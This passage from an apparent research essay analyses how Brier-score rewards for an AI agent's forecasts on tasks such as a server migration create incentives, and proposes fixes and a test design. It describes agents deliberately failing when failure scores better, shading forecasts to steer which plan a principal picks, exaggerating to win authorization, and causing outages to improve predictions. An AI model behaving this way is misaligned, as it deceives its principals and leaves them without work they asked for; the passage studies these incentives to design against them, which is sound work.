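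Answering a question also takes one attempt, whereas a migration gives an agent 40 hours to notice that its forecast is about to be wrong. An agent that said 0.1 on Monday and finds on Thursday that the work is going well has a reason to slow down. Under the reward with k = 1, finishing gives it 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and failing gives it −0.01, so it should still finish. With k = 2, finishing gives −0.62 and failing gives −0.02, so it scores higher by failing. Letting it amend the forecast reduces this pressure, but under time-averaged scoring Monday's forecast still counts for the hours it was in force.

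### Forecasts shaded to win approval

An agent can also distort a forecast to influence what the principal decides. Suppose it offers two plans, one with a 0.5 chance of success and one with a 0.2 chance. The principal chooses the plan with the higher forecast and applies the Brier score to that forecast alone. If the agent is honest, the principal chooses the better plan, and the agent's expected loss is 0.25. If the agent reports 0.1 for the better plan and 0.2 for the worse one, the principal chooses the worse plan, and the expected loss is only 0.16.

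Nobody could detect the lie from the record, because the agent's forecast for the chosen plan was accurate and how the other plan would have gone can't be observed. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a choice between two roads. A forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there, so that everyone takes Route B, which is easier to predict.

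Comparing the agent's score with a baseline doesn't prevent this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company must choose between solar and wind energy, and an expert earns points only for improving on an earlier forecast. That forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

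An agent may also have its own reasons to want approval. Suppose the principal authorizes a week's work only if the forecast is at least 0.7, and the agent believes the chance of success is 0.6. Saying 0.7 raises its expected Brier loss for the week only from 0.24 to 0.25. If a refused week adds no loss, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever it values authorization at more than 0.25 points. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) presents scoring rules for experts who care about the decision. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, the principal compensates the expert for decisions the expert dislikes, but the decision is assumed not to affect the event. That assumption fails here because the migration can't succeed if the principal refuses it.

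Chen and colleagues propose choosing the plan partly at random. The principal might run the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. She then divides the score by the probability of choosing the plan she ran, so a plan she runs one time in ten counts ten times as much. Over many weeks, each forecast has the same effect on the score as if she had tested every plan. An honest agent now has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 whichever plan she favours. Forecasting 0.1 for the better plan raises this to 0.57, so lying no longer reduces the agent's expected loss.

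The drawback is that the principal sometimes has to run a plan she believes is worse. In the example, this lowers the average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.47. Running the other plan just 1% of the time lowers it only to 0.497, but makes the score vary much more. If the agent gives that plan a 0.2 chance and it succeeds, the penalty is 0.64 / 0.01 = 64, whereas ordinary penalties are below 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that every plan must have some chance of being chosen, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about a plan the principal will never run. The principal would first have to remove any plan she could not accept, such as one that erases the only copy of the invoices, and do without reliable forecasts for it.

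In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the randomness by asking the expert only to recommend one plan, which the principal always follows, and to forecast its result. They prove that a scoring rule can then reliably reward the best recommendation only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

For example, suppose an agent recommends a migration plan and can buy any fraction of a share that pays $1 if the migration succeeds and nothing if it fails. The price rises steadily from $0 to $1 per share as the agent buys up to a full share. If the agent thinks the plan has a 0.5 chance of success, it buys half a share, because buying more would cost more than the extra is worth to it. It pays 12.5 cents and expects to receive 25, for a profit of 12.5 cents. If it instead recommended a plan with a 0.2 chance, it would buy a fifth of a share and expect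 a profit of only 2 cents. So it recommends the plan it thinks is more likely to succeed, and the amount it buys shows how likely it thinks success is.

The reward that Damani and colleagues used is the same scheme. Because y is either 0 or 1, y − (p − y)² equals 2py − p², which is twice the profit from buying a fraction p of a share at these prices. A developer who trains an agent with k = 1 therefore also gives it a reason to recommend the plan most likely to succeed.

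Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a principal who scores this way cannot, in general, also reward accurate forecasts of anything other than the expected value of the recommended plan. If the agent earned extra points for predicting outages well, it might recommend a plan that was sure to cause one. Boeken and colleagues offer a partial solution, which requires the principal to know beforehand that the best plan beats every other by at least a certain amount. She can then add an accuracy score that is too small to change the recommendation. If two plans have success chances of 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 0.3, so an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 0.3 would be safe.

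Another option is to use two forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that they compete, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Neither then gets an advantage from a plan that is easy to predict. If one gives too pessimistic a forecast for the better plan, the other can gain by correcting it. The paper proves that the principal ends up with the best plan if she believes the more favourable forecast for each one. This might fail if the two forecasters were copies of one model and cooperated.

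A principal could also get the plan from the agent and the outage forecast from a separate model that has no role in making the plan and no access to the firm's systems. That model can't cause an outage to improve its score, although its forecasts can still affect how people react.

### Scores for training and scores for information

All of these distortions depend on pressure on the agent to score better. That pressure is much weaker if the principal uses the score only to decide how far to trust the next forecast, and nobody uses it to change or choose agents. If a developer uses the score as a training reward, training adjusts the model towards whatever raises the score, including deliberate failure if that raises it.

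Firms seldom use a score only for information. Suppose a firm tries two versions of an agent. One attempts every job and forecasts honestly. The other abandons any job that looks doubtful and forecasts 0 for it. If the firm keeps the version with the better Brier score, it will keep the one that gives up, even though neither version was trained on its score. The same can happen if a developer trains its next model on the check-in records that scored well.

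Showing an agent its own record can also change what it does. Several of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more selective about contracts when shown their records, without any training. This was useful because the contracts could lose money. An agent that sees only its forecast scores could similarly start turning down difficult work that the principal wants done.

If a developer trains on forecasts, the derivation above suggests including success in the reward and keeping the weight on the Brier score at 1 or below. The developer then needs to define success as carefully as the scoring rule. An agent rewarded for "all ten services moved by Friday" has a reason to skip the backups, and may move the payments service if that helps it finish.

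None of the papers on scoring rules discussed here includes a test on language models. Their proofs assume a forecaster that understands the rule and pursues the best expected score, which a language model may not do. The closest tests are the training experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Hathidara. They found no sign of the problem, but neither was designed to test whether a model would fail on purpose when failure would score better.

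A developer could test this on a simulated migration. The developer could train copies of a model with k set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If the theory describes language models well, success on hard tasks should fall only in the copies with k above 1. To test an agent without training it, the developer could tell it in a random half of the runs that its forecasts will count towards whether it may continue, then compare its success rates in the two halves. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, would require about 280 runs in each half. In the same runs, the developer could offer the agent two plans whose success rates the developer already knows, to see whether the agent understates the better plan's chance of success.
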